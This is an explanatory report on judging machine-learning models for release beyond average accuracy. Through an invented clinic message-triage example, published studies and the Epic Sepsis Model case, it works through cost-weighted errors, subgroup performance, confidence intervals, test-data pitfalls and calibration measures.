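# Judging an AI model for release beyond average accuracy: calibration, robustness to perturbation and interpretability for review

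## What has to be decided when a model is released

Before an organisation puts a machine-learning model into service, someone has to judge whether its outputs are good enough for the job. The usual evidence is average accuracy, the share of test cases the model gets right. This figure is less informative than it seems for a model that does one job inside a larger system. It counts all errors equally, regardless of how much harm they do or who is harmed. It does not show whether the model's stated confidence is reliable, and the test cases may differ from those the model will handle in use. A release decision therefore needs further checks, most of which start from a few simple counts.

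### Components and systems

A component is a trained model that does one job inside a larger system of software and people. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, compared definitions in academic papers, laws and standards and found that many of them blur the boundary between model and system. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The EU's AI Act makes much the same distinction in a recital, which describes models as essential components of AI systems but not systems on their own.

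How well a system works can depend a good deal on parts outside the model. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, describe a system that looks for signs of crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, in patients' chat messages to Cerebral, an American telehealth company. A filter first drops messages that contain none of 275 common crisis words and phrases. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, scores the rest. Every ten minutes a script posts the high-scoring messages to a chat channel, where crisis specialists read each one. In October 2022 the daily median time from a patient's message to a specialist's decision ranged from 8 to 13 minutes, compared with an average of more than nine hours before the system was introduced. The comparison had no control group, and the ten-minute schedule and the specialists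 on duty presumably account for part of the improvement. Of the 17 crisis messages that the system missed, four never reached the classifier because the filter's list lacked phrases such as "tired of being alive".

The rest of the system can also limit the harm from a model's mistakes. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, treats a learned model as an unreliable part that engineers have to design around. The chapter *From Models to Systems* borrows the example of a smart toaster whose model sets the toasting time. The model will sometimes burn the toast, but a cheap thermal fuse keeps the toaster from setting the kitchen on fire. The same chapter reports that at the hotel site Booking.com, more accurate models of customers' travel preferences did not reliably raise sales and sometimes lowered them.

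In medicine, too, a model can pass external validation and still do no good. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, points out that its predictions may come too late, repeat what clinicians already know or set off too many alerts. According to another review, *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, in all the studies that found clinical benefit, the output led directly to a specific action that somebody could take at once. Sepsis warnings, which several people have to interpret and pass on, gave more variable results. The pattern is plausible, though only 13 of the records in that review (4.7%) reported verified measures of workflow or process.

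### The clinic example

This report uses one invented example throughout, a clinic that receives written messages from patients. Most messages are about appointments or prescriptions, but a few need attention the same day. A model gives each message a score between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the message is urgent. If the score reaches a threshold, a nurse calls the patient that day. Otherwise, the message waits in the ordinary queue.

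The developers need to test the model on held-out data, which are cases they kept out of training so that the model cannot succeed by memorising them. Suppose they set aside 10,000 past messages, and nurses labelled 500 of them urgent. The prevalence, or share of cases with the outcome, is then 5%. Suppose also that the clinic sets a provisional threshold of 0.20, so a message scoring 0.30 leads to a callback and one scoring 0.10 does not. Every message then falls into one of four groups.

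| | Urgent (500) | Not urgent (9,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.20 or more: a nurse calls back | 400 true positives | 800 false positives |
| Score below 0.20: the message waits | 100 false negatives | 8,700 true negatives |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, here (400 + 8,700) / 10,000, or 91%. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the share of urgent messages that the model flags, here 400 out of 500, or 80%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged messages that are urgent, here 400 out of 1,200, or 33%. All three change when the clinic moves the threshold.

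AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of discrimination, meaning how well the scores rank cases with the outcome above cases without it. It does not depend on any one threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen urgent message has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-urgent one. If the clinic's model has an AUROC of 0.94, the urgent message has the higher score in 94% of such pairs. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5.

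None of these figures includes what the errors cost. Let a needless callback cost the clinic 1 unit, mostly a nurse's time, and let a missed urgent message cost 19 units, because a patient who needed help that day waited. Correct decisions cost nothing extra. The total is then

cost = 1 × false positives + 19 × false negatives.

The total cost for the model above is 800 + 1,900 = 2,700 units. A clinic that never called anyone back would be 95% accurate, because it would be right about all 9,500 non-urgent messages, but its total cost would be 500 × 19 = 9,500 units. Anyone choosing on accuracy alone would prefer that policy to the model, even though its total is 6,800 units higher. Calling everyone back also has a total cost of 9,500 units, with an accuracy of 5%. The two totals match because there are 19 non-urgent messages for each urgent one, and a missed urgent message costs 19 times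 as much as an unnecessary callback. Kästner recommends comparing any model with trivial baselines like these before interpreting its accuracy.

Swaminathan and colleagues tested a system for detecting crises in patient messages on 102,471 messages in live use. Only 0.55% of the messages were crises, so a system that flagged nothing would have been about 99.5% accurate. Their system had a sensitivity of 0.975, a precision of 0.66 and an AUROC of 0.975. The sensitivity may be too high, because a message counted as a true negative if the system did not flag it and staff never reported it as a crisis. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis*, which covers models that triage referrals to specialists, describes a model for ear, nose and throat clinics that did worse. It found the most urgent referrals with a sensitivity of 0.624 and a precision of 0.492, judged against the categories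 that clinicians had assigned in the past.

The 19 is a judgement about consequences and cannot be derived from a test set. Swaminathan and colleagues asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would review by hand to avoid missing one crisis. After discussing their answers, the group settled on 20.

Such a figure also depends on what happens to the messages the model does not flag. If the clinic's staff read the ordinary queue within the hour, the loss from a miss might be 3 units instead of 19. With the same threshold, and therefore the same 91% accuracy, the model would then produce a total loss of 1,100 units, against 1,500 for never calling back. That is a reduction of 400 units, compared with 6,800 before. If the loss per miss were below 2 units, the clinic would do better without the model unless it raised the threshold.

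Test results also depend on the choice of test cases. On 481 past messages, the crisis detector had an AUROC of 0.82 and correctly passed over only 12% of the non-crisis messages. In live use, after the developers had retrained it on all their labelled messages, it correctly passed over 97% of them. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to sampling. Because crises were so rare, they had enriched the earlier test set with messages that patients sent in the week before a known crisis, and even the harmless ones were hard to tell from a call for help. Here the test data made the system look worse than it was. Kästner describes the opposite as the common case, with accuracy often much lower in production than in offline tests.

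### Three further questions

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) sorts performance measures into five domains: discrimination, calibration, overall performance, classification and clinical utility. Accuracy, sensitivity and precision belong to classification. The paper recommends concentrating on discrimination, calibration and utility, meaning whether the model leads to better decisions on average. Even a model that does well on all of these may fail on slightly different inputs, or its correct predictions may depend on patterns that will not last. Calibration, robustness to perturbation and interpretability therefore each need a separate check.

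A model is well calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the messages scored 0.80 turn out to be urgent. The clinic can then treat a score as a probability when it decides whom to call. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on how the scores rank the messages. If a software change halved every score, the AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold of 0.20 would catch only the messages that used to score 0.40 or more. The crisis detector shows that calibration matters in practice. With well-calibrated scores, a cost ratio of 20 to 1 implies acting at about 0.048, but the threshold in service, which the developers chose by minimising cost on their own data, was 0.01. The expected calibration error, the average gap between score and observed frequency, is a common summary of miscalibration.

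Robustness means that the output stays stable when the input changes in ways that should not matter, such as a typing error or a different greeting. Deciding on release requires judging whether the test set results will hold for the messages patients actually write.

Interpretability covers methods for finding out what in the input, or inside the model, produced an output. These methods can help reviewers judge whether the model is right for reasons that will hold in use. Suppose the clinic's receptionists used to add a standard line whenever they forwarded a worrying message. A model could learn to look for that line, do well on held-out messages from the same years, and then fail when the clinic changed its forms.

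A fourth matter is whom the errors affect. Assessing this requires counting errors separately for each slice (a defined subset of cases, such as messages from older patients), but it doesn't require another property.

### Where language models fit

A language model can replace an ordinary classifier in the system. The counts above still apply once somebody has defined a correct output, which is harder for some tasks than others.

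Classification is the simplest case. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients’ Message Classifications* describes prompting OpenAI's GPT-4o to label patients' messages as urgent or not, with a logistic regression as the baseline. The four outcomes (true and false positives, true and false negatives) still apply. But a model that replies with only a label gives no probability score, and getting a usable one takes extra work.

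A language model that routes messages can send them to the wrong queue. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that a small language model, fine-tuned to sort messages into three levels of urgency, reached an accuracy of 0.81. Its macro-F1, which averages a measure combining precision and sensitivity over the three levels, was also 0.81. Qwen, a general-purpose model that had seen no examples of the task, reached a macro-F1 of 0.295. Patient privacy kept the researchers from assembling a suitable set of real messages, so they tested on synthetic ones, and the scores are weak evidence of how either model would perform on a real inbox. The whole pipeline got the urgency right for 76% of messages in a sample of 50, which is too small to distinguish that result from 81%.

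A language model can also judge texts by comparing or grading them. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which a model decides which of two patients' messages is more urgent, and software then sorts the inbox from many such decisions. An error is a pair in the wrong order, and the clinic needs no threshold as long as staff work down the list. A mildly urgent message could still end up at the bottom of the list every day, so the paper suggests taking waiting time into account, since some health systems require a reply within 72 hours. Several rounds of filtering kept the test pairs where the clinician's response made the order clear, so close calls, where a judge would be most useful, are probably scarcer in the test than in an inbox.

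Free-text answering is the hardest task to evaluate because many different replies to a patient may be acceptable. Kästner lists the usual substitutes for checking against a single correct answer, which are measuring similarity to a reference answer, asking people to rate the output, or checking single properties such as factual correctness. Once evaluators have chosen how to judge answers, the model's score becomes the probability that its own answer is right, and they need to compare the consequences of a wrong answer with those of no answer.

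An AI agent, which takes actions as well as producing text, is more than the model inside it. The European Commission notes in its guidance on the AI Act that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually has some form of interface. Testing the model therefore covers only part of what an organisation would be releasing.

### Who decides what

The team that builds the clinic's model chooses the data, trains the model and runs the first tests. A reviewer decides whether it goes into service. A nurse oversees individual decisions, seeing one message and one score on the screen for each.

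American bank regulators have long experience with the reviewer's role. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to stay objective, and have the standing to get changes made. This review generally takes place before a model's first use. The guidance is not binding, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative AI. Its description of the role still fits a clinic, particularly because it treats the rigour of a review as more important than the organisational structure. It also covers models from outside vendors, who may withhold code and data. A reviewer at a clinic that buys its model may face the same limits, but still has to obtain evidence that the model suits that clinic's messages.

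The legal text closest to the nurse's role is Article 14 of the AI Act, which will apply to high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the category. It requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

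A nurse can see that a particular message with a score of 0.80 is harmless, but she can't tell from one message whether four in five such messages are urgent. The reviewer has 10,000 results but can't see the patient who is waiting, and so depends on conditions fixed in advance, known as a release gate. The reviewer approves the model for a particular use. In the Federal Reserve's words, even a sound and accurate model "can exhibit high model risk if it is misapplied or misused", and extending a model to a new use calls for fresh analysis. If the clinic later let the software close low-scoring messages unread, a miss would count for far more than 19 units, and the reviewer would have to decide again.

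## Checking what average accuracy hides

### Equal accuracy, unequal cost

Two models with the same accuracy can differ widely in how much harm their mistakes do. Suppose the clinic has two candidate models and runs both on the same 10,000 test messages, 500 of them urgent.

| | Urgent messages missed | Needless callbacks | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | 200 | 96% | 200 + 19 × 200 = 4,000 |
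| Model B | 50 | 350 | 96% | 350 + 19 × 50 = 1,300 |

Each model makes 400 errors. Model B has 150 fewer misses and 150 more needless callbacks, and because a miss counts 19 times as much as a needless callback, its weighted total is about a third of model A's. Model A's total is also higher than the 2,700 units for the model in the earlier example, which was only 91% accurate.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, put the relation between accuracy and cost into a formula. They work with regret, the average cost per case compared with a model that makes no errors. Let a false positive cost c and a false negative 1 − c, so that the two costs add up to 1. For n cases,

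regret = c × (false positives / n) + (1 − c) × (false negatives / n).

If the two errors cost the same, c is 1/2 and regret is half the error rate, which gives

accuracy = 1 − 2 × regret.

The clinic's two models tie only if a miss costs as much as a needless callback. Both then have a regret of 0.02 and therefore an accuracy of 0.96. But the clinic's costs are 1 and 19, so c = 1/20, or 0.05. Regret is then 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.02 for model A, and 0.05 × 0.035 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.0065 for model B. Multiplying these by 20 and by 10,000 messages gives back the totals of 4,000 and 1,300.

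Few researchers seem to report metrics that better reflect the consequences of errors. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to identify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML on machine learning, FAccT on fairness and accountability, and CHIL on health. Accuracy was the most common metric for binary classifiers at ICML and FAccT, with a share above 50%, while CHIL papers favoured AUROC. The counts are approximate because the model was small, and the metrics reported in research papers may differ from those used in release decisions.

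Switching to AUROC does not settle how to weigh false positives against false negatives. When scores are calibrated, AUROC is also an average of regret over many thresholds, with each threshold weighted by how many cases the model happens to score near it. The model's scores then determine the relative weight of the two errors, which should come from someone's judgement about patients. Flores and colleagues think AUROC is better suited to rationing, such as when a hospital must rank patients for a limited number of intensive-care beds.

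### Whom the errors fall on

A cost total is still an average over patients. Suppose 500 of the test messages come from patients writing in a second language, and the clinic reports model B's results for these messages separately.

| Model B | Second language (500) | All other messages (9,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 96.8% |
| Urgent messages caught | 15 of 25 (60%) | 435 of 475 (92%) |
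| Needless callbacks | 90 of 475 (19%) | 260 of 9,025 (3%) |
| Cost per message | 0.56 units | 0.11 units |

A reviewer who saw only the 96% accuracy and 90% sensitivity over all messages would not notice the slice. It contains 5% of the messages but accounts for 22% of the total cost.

With only 25 urgent messages in the slice, 60% is a rough estimate of its sensitivity. A 95% confidence interval shows how rough. For a proportion p measured on n cases, a common choice is the Wilson score interval,

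(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The model caught 15 of the 25 urgent second-language messages, which gives a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of about 41% to 77%. It may therefore catch three-quarters of such messages or fewer than half. The interval for accuracy is narrower, at 76% to 83%, because it uses all 500 messages in the slice. To estimate sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points, the clinic would need about 92 urgent messages from the slice. At a prevalence of 5%, that means labelling about 1,850 second-language messages.

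The reviewer can be confident that model B does worse on these messages, but can't tell how much worse. If the model missed 10% of urgent messages in every slice, ten or more misses out of 25 would occur by chance in fewer than 1 slice in 10,000.

Smaller gaps are harder to interpret, especially when a team checks many slices. By the same calculation, a slice with 25 urgent messages has about a 10% chance of showing a sensitivity of 80% or less even if nothing is wrong. A team that checks 40 such slices, by age band, site, time of day and so on, should expect about four false findings. One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance level of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With 40 slices, a gap counts only if chance would produce one that large less than 0.125% of the time. The second-language result easily meets this threshold, but a slice where the model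 catches 20 of 25 urgent messages does not. The model may still perform worse on that slice, because 25 cases are too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 80% from one of 90%.

### Subsets that nobody has labelled

The clinic can check second-language messages only if it has recorded which ones they are. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the term hidden stratification for data with unrecognised subsets that may affect a model's performance. They describe three ways of finding such subsets and try each on X-rays.

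In schema completion, a specialist lists the relevant subsets in advance and labels the test cases accordingly. A model for detecting hip fractures had an AUROC of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 0.981. A radiologist then labelled the fractures by type, which showed that sensitivity was 0.911 for cervical fractures, which are less common, and 0.900 for subtle ones. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the interval around 0.900 is wide, from roughly 0.76 to 0.96. Schema completion is slow, and it cannot reveal a subset the specialist did not think of.

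Error auditing means looking for patterns in a model's mistakes. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a chest X-ray model and noticed that many of the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) cases it missed had no chest drain, the usual treatment. The model's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients who were already being treated, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The model probably used the drain as a shortcut, a type of fault covered in the section on interpretability.

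Algorithmic measurement uses software to make the first search for groups of images on which the model does poorly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the test images by the model's internal features, using k-means, a standard clustering method, and compared error rates between clusters. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed drains, against 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person inspecting the two would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. On X-rays of bones and joints, the clusters did not usefully separate the known subsets.

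An error audit is a good first step for the clinic, because a nurse can read model B's 50 missed messages in an afternoon. But the audit can reveal little about a rare kind of emergency, which may account for only one of those messages or none.

### Automatic subgroup discovery

Newer methods search on a larger scale for weak subgroups, those on which a model performs poorly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding groups whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a set margin and whose members have enough in common for a person to interpret the group. Researchers often test such methods on data where they already know the weak groups. For example, *CB-SLICE* (2026) takes the ten most typical members of each discovered group and counts how many belong to the known weak group. This tests whether a method can find a group that exists, but how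 many of the reported groups are real matters more for a release decision.

The software in *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) searches combinations of recorded attributes, such as sex and marital status, for groups with an unusually low AUROC. It then tests each group on separate data against 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance, correcting for multiple comparisons.

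| Dataset | Cases in total | Subgroups found | Passed on separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 199,523 | 100 | 99 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 100 | 77 |
| Bank | 45,211 | 100 | 22 |
| Credit | 30,000 | 100 | 38 |
| Approval | 690 | 41 | 0 |

The search in these runs favoured large groups with balanced positive and negative cases. When Siegl and colleagues removed that preference, the five worst groups in each dataset averaged only 22 to 29 cases, and 1 of the 25 groups passed. A search for the most extreme AUROC therefore tends to return small groups on which the model did badly by chance.

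The same problem arises with language models. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) compare a model's error rates on test questions with and without a given property, such as being long. They shuffle the property labels among the questions to see how large a gap chance can produce, then measure any gap that survives this test again on held-out questions. In one analysis, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about documents, 20 of 34 properties showed a gap of at least 10 points. Only one gap was larger than chance would readily explain, and it shrank from 36 points to 5 on the held-out questions, so none of the 20 was confirmed.

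Some of the 20 may still be real. In simulations with about 115 questions, the number available from that benchmark, the procedure confirmed a true gap of 15 points less than 4% of the time. It confirmed the gap 80% of the time only when the true gap was about 46 points. A small test set produces many false leads and hides real weaknesses, and the only real fix is more labelled cases.

The results look better with plenty of data. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They formed 15 groups by clustering one set of images and measured performance on another 22,281. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, sex and type of image. In 11 of the 15 groups, accuracy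 differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining images after a Bonferroni correction. The model's sensitivity was 0.10 in one group, which was mostly heavy men.

Part of this spread follows from the method. The clustering uses the model's own predictions, and any group of high-scoring images will have high sensitivity and low specificity (the share of negative cases the model correctly classifies). In the worst group, sensitivity was 0.98 and specificity was 0.02. AUROC, which depends less on where the scores lie, differed significantly only in that group. Bissoto and colleagues could not explain some of the groups from the available records. They suggest passing cases from such a group to a specialist anyway, which seems reasonable if the group's error rate is known to be high.

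### How test data can mislead

A search can find only the weaknesses that the test cases expose. *GH-ESD* (2025), which proposes another discovery method, names the coverage and bias of the evaluation data as an inherent limit. The most detailed advice on test data comes from pathology. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) summarises the work of a committee of developers, pathologists and researchers. Most of its advice also applies in the clinic.

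A test set should represent the cases that the model will meet. Homeyer and colleagues recommend taking every case from a given period, at the point in the workflow where the model would run, and keeping difficult cases that fall within the intended use. If the clinic's developers dropped every message on which two nurses disagreed, the test would be easier than the work the model would face in the clinic. The committee also advises against synthetic test data, because the methods that generate it rely on simplified models of real variation.

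Leakage occurs when information from the test cases reaches the model during development. Pathology software cuts each slide into small tiles, and if developers split the tiles at random between training and test data, pieces of the same slide end up in both. The clinic would make the same mistake by splitting its data message by message. A patient who writes about chest pain on Monday and again on Tuesday could appear in both sets, and the model could score well on the test by recognising the patient's phrasing. Splitting by patient prevents this, but a model can still learn the habits of one site, so Homeyer and colleagues also want test cases from different sites.

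Reusing a test set to choose between versions of a model inflates the winner's measured performance. Suppose developers try 20 versions, all with a true sensitivity of 90%, and keep the one that does best on the 500 urgent test messages. If the versions err independently, luck will raise the winner's measured sensitivity to about 92.5%. Versions of one model tend to make similar errors, so the actual inflation would be smaller. Homeyer and colleagues recommend using a test set only once, on the finished product.

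Finally, the interval for 15 out of 25 is valid only if the 25 messages are independent. Several messages from one patient about one problem provide less information than messages from several patients. The usual correction divides the number of messages by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of messages per patient and ρ is the correlation between them. If the 25 urgent messages came from ten patients and ρ were 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 14 independent messages, and the interval would widen to roughly 35% to 81%.

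### The Epic Sepsis Model

A large test set doesn't make an evaluation reliable if its labels measure the wrong thing. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a major American supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

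In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%), and only 12% of its 6,971 alerts were right. These counts imply an accuracy of about 80%, compared with 93% if the hospital had never raised an alert.

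In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, traces the gap to two choices Epic made in building the model. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised them. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. That seems fair, but a hospital buys such a model to catch what its staff would otherwise miss, and Epic's test could not show whether it did. The model also performed poorly at some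 other sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside validations with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a clinical definition of sepsis and the option of training on a hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a threshold that works at one hospital may not work at another.

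The new figures may make the model look somewhat better than it is. Following Epic's advice, the study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of cases, depending on the site. Clinicians also saw the new version's alerts, which could have prompted some of the tests and prescriptions that define a case.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the second problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by running the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Across 198,494 encounters, its AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they applied. But under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, AUROC was only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted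 for 4,328 of the 5,832 cases. The 135,163 visits that ended with the patient going home presumably raised the overall figure considerably, since few of those patients had sepsis and most must have been easy to rank below those who did.

Health care organisations have been slow to replace the old version. Dutta and colleagues report that 125 organisations were using it in May 2025, while 78 were using the new one. Wong and colleagues report that by August, 95 organisations had the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

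### When accuracy is a fair summary

Accuracy is a legitimate way to rank models when both kinds of error do equal harm and the cases are much alike. By the identity above, ranking models by accuracy is then the same as ranking them by the harm their errors cause. Flores and colleagues accept this, provided that prevalence is stable and the people affected agree on the trade-off, but they think these conditions rarely hold.

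Average accuracy is nearly enough to judge some components. Suppose the clinic used a second model to sort routine messages into appointments and prescriptions. A receptionist could correct either mistake in a few seconds by forwarding the message, so accuracy would be most of what the reviewer needs to know.

The more accurate model can cost less even when misses and needless callbacks have different costs. A model with 250 needless callbacks and 100 misses is 96.5% accurate, against 96% for model B. It costs less than model B as long as a miss costs less than twice as much as a callback. At the clinic's ratio of 19 to 1, model B costs less despite its lower accuracy. If one model makes fewer errors of both kinds, it costs less at any ratio.

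Even when all errors are equally serious, it matters how much a model's accuracy changes with the mix of messages. Models A and B are tied on the present mix, but if the share of urgent messages doubled to 10%, model A's accuracy would fall to 94.1% and model B's to 95.7%. If second-language messages grew from 5% to 20% of the inbox, model B's accuracy would drop to about 93.5% without any change to the model.

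## Measuring whether scores match outcomes

The error counts so far depend only on which side of the threshold each message falls. To choose that threshold, the clinic also needs to know what the scores mean. A nurse who sees a score of 0.20 will read it as a one-in-five chance that the message is urgent, so someone has to check whether about one in five messages scored 0.20 are urgent.

### Two meanings of calibration

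Let S be the score that the model gives a message, and let Y be 1 if the message is urgent and 0 if it is not. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every score v that it gives,

P(Y = 1 | S = v) = v.

Calibration is a property of groups of messages with the same score. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out that two forecasters can both be calibrated and still give different chances of rain for the same day, because each forecast is an average over a different set of days.

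Many machine-learning papers measure something else under the same name. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define calibration in terms of the model's confidence in its top answer. If Ŷ is the answer that the model considers most probable and P̂ is its confidence in that answer, they require that, for every confidence level p,

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p.

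This definition suits a model that picks one of many classes, or a language model that answers a question. It is a weaker test of the clinic's model. A message with a score of 0.20 has the top answer "not urgent" with a confidence of 0.80, so the test pools it with the messages that score 0.80. Suppose 300 of 1,000 messages scored 0.20 are urgent, and 900 of 1,000 messages scored 0.80 are. The top answer is then right for 700 + 900 of the 2,000 messages, or 80%, so the confidence is perfectly calibrated. Yet every score is 0.10 too low. The clinic acts on the probability of urgency, so it needs the first definition. If a vendor reports a calibration figure, the reviewer should ask which definition it uses.

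### Drawing and reading a reliability diagram

Suppose the clinic tests a third model, C, on its 10,000 messages. To keep the arithmetic simple, model C gives only four different scores.

| Score | Messages | Urgent | Observed frequency (95% interval) | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 8,000 | 40 | 0.005 (0.004 to 0.007) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 80 | 0.08 (0.065 to 0.098) | 0.06 too low | 0.006 |
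| 0.20 | 600 | 120 | 0.20 (0.17 to 0.23) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 400 | 260 | 0.65 (0.60 to 0.70) | 0.15 too high | 0.006 |

A reliability diagram plots the score on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model has all its points on the diagonal. Scores are too low where points lie above the diagonal and too high where they lie below it. Model C has two points on the diagonal, one above it at (0.02, 0.08) and one below it at (0.80, 0.65). The intervals, calculated with the Wilson formula in the previous section, show that chance does not explain either gap.

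Most models give thousands of different scores, so the analyst sorts the cases into bins by score and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average score. Alternatively, the analyst can fit a smooth curve through the individual cases. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram does not show how many cases each bin contains, so a histogram of the scores underneath is useful. When the outcome is rare, a logarithmic scale also helps. On ordinary axes, model C's point at 0.02 is in the bottom left corner, where a reader could easily overlook that urgent messages are four times as common as the score implies.

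The expected calibration error condenses the diagram into one number. If bin k contains n_k of the n cases, with average score s_k and observed frequency o_k, then

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) × |o_k − s_k|.

For model C, ECE is 0.1 × 0.06 + 0.04 × 0.15 = 0.012, with half from the 0.02 group and half from the 0.80 group. These equal contributions have different consequences. The 0.02 group contains 1,000 messages that look nearly harmless, but 80 of them are urgent, while the 0.80 group contains 400 messages that a nurse would probably see anyway. ECE also doesn't show whether the scores in each bin are too high or too low. Guo and colleagues also define the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. For model C it is 0.15, which reflects only the 0.80 group.

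### Four levels of calibration

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They test it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

| Level | What has to match | ADNEX | Model C |
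|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average score and overall frequency | 23% more malignant tumours than predicted | 500 urgent messages predicted, 500 observed |
| Weak | The above, plus the spread of the scores | Slope 0.93 | Slope about 0.80 |
| Moderate | Observed frequency at every score | Curve almost entirely above the diagonal, ECE 0.091 | Gaps at 0.02 and 0.80, ECE 0.012 |
| Strong | Observed frequency for every combination of inputs | Unattainable in practice | Unattainable in practice |

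Mean calibration compares the total number of events a model predicts with the number observed. ADNEX's scores add up to about 353 expected malignant tumours, against 434 observed, an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.23. Model C passes this test exactly, because its scores add up to the 500 urgent messages observed. It predicts 60 too few in the 0.02 group and 60 too many in the 0.80 group, and the two errors cancel.

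The weak level adds a test of spread. The analyst fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's own score,

log-odds(Y = 1) = a + b × log-odds(S),

and reads off the slope b. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme, so the high ones are too high and the low ones too low. Model C's slope of about 0.80 reveals the problem that its total conceals. ADNEX's slope of 0.93 has a 95% interval of 0.83 to 1.05, so the spread is about right and the fault lies in the general level. Fixing b at 1 and fitting only a gives the calibration intercept, which is 0.81 for ADNEX. The odds of malignancy are therefore about 2.2 times what the model states, and a stated probability of 0.20 corresponds to roughly 0.36.

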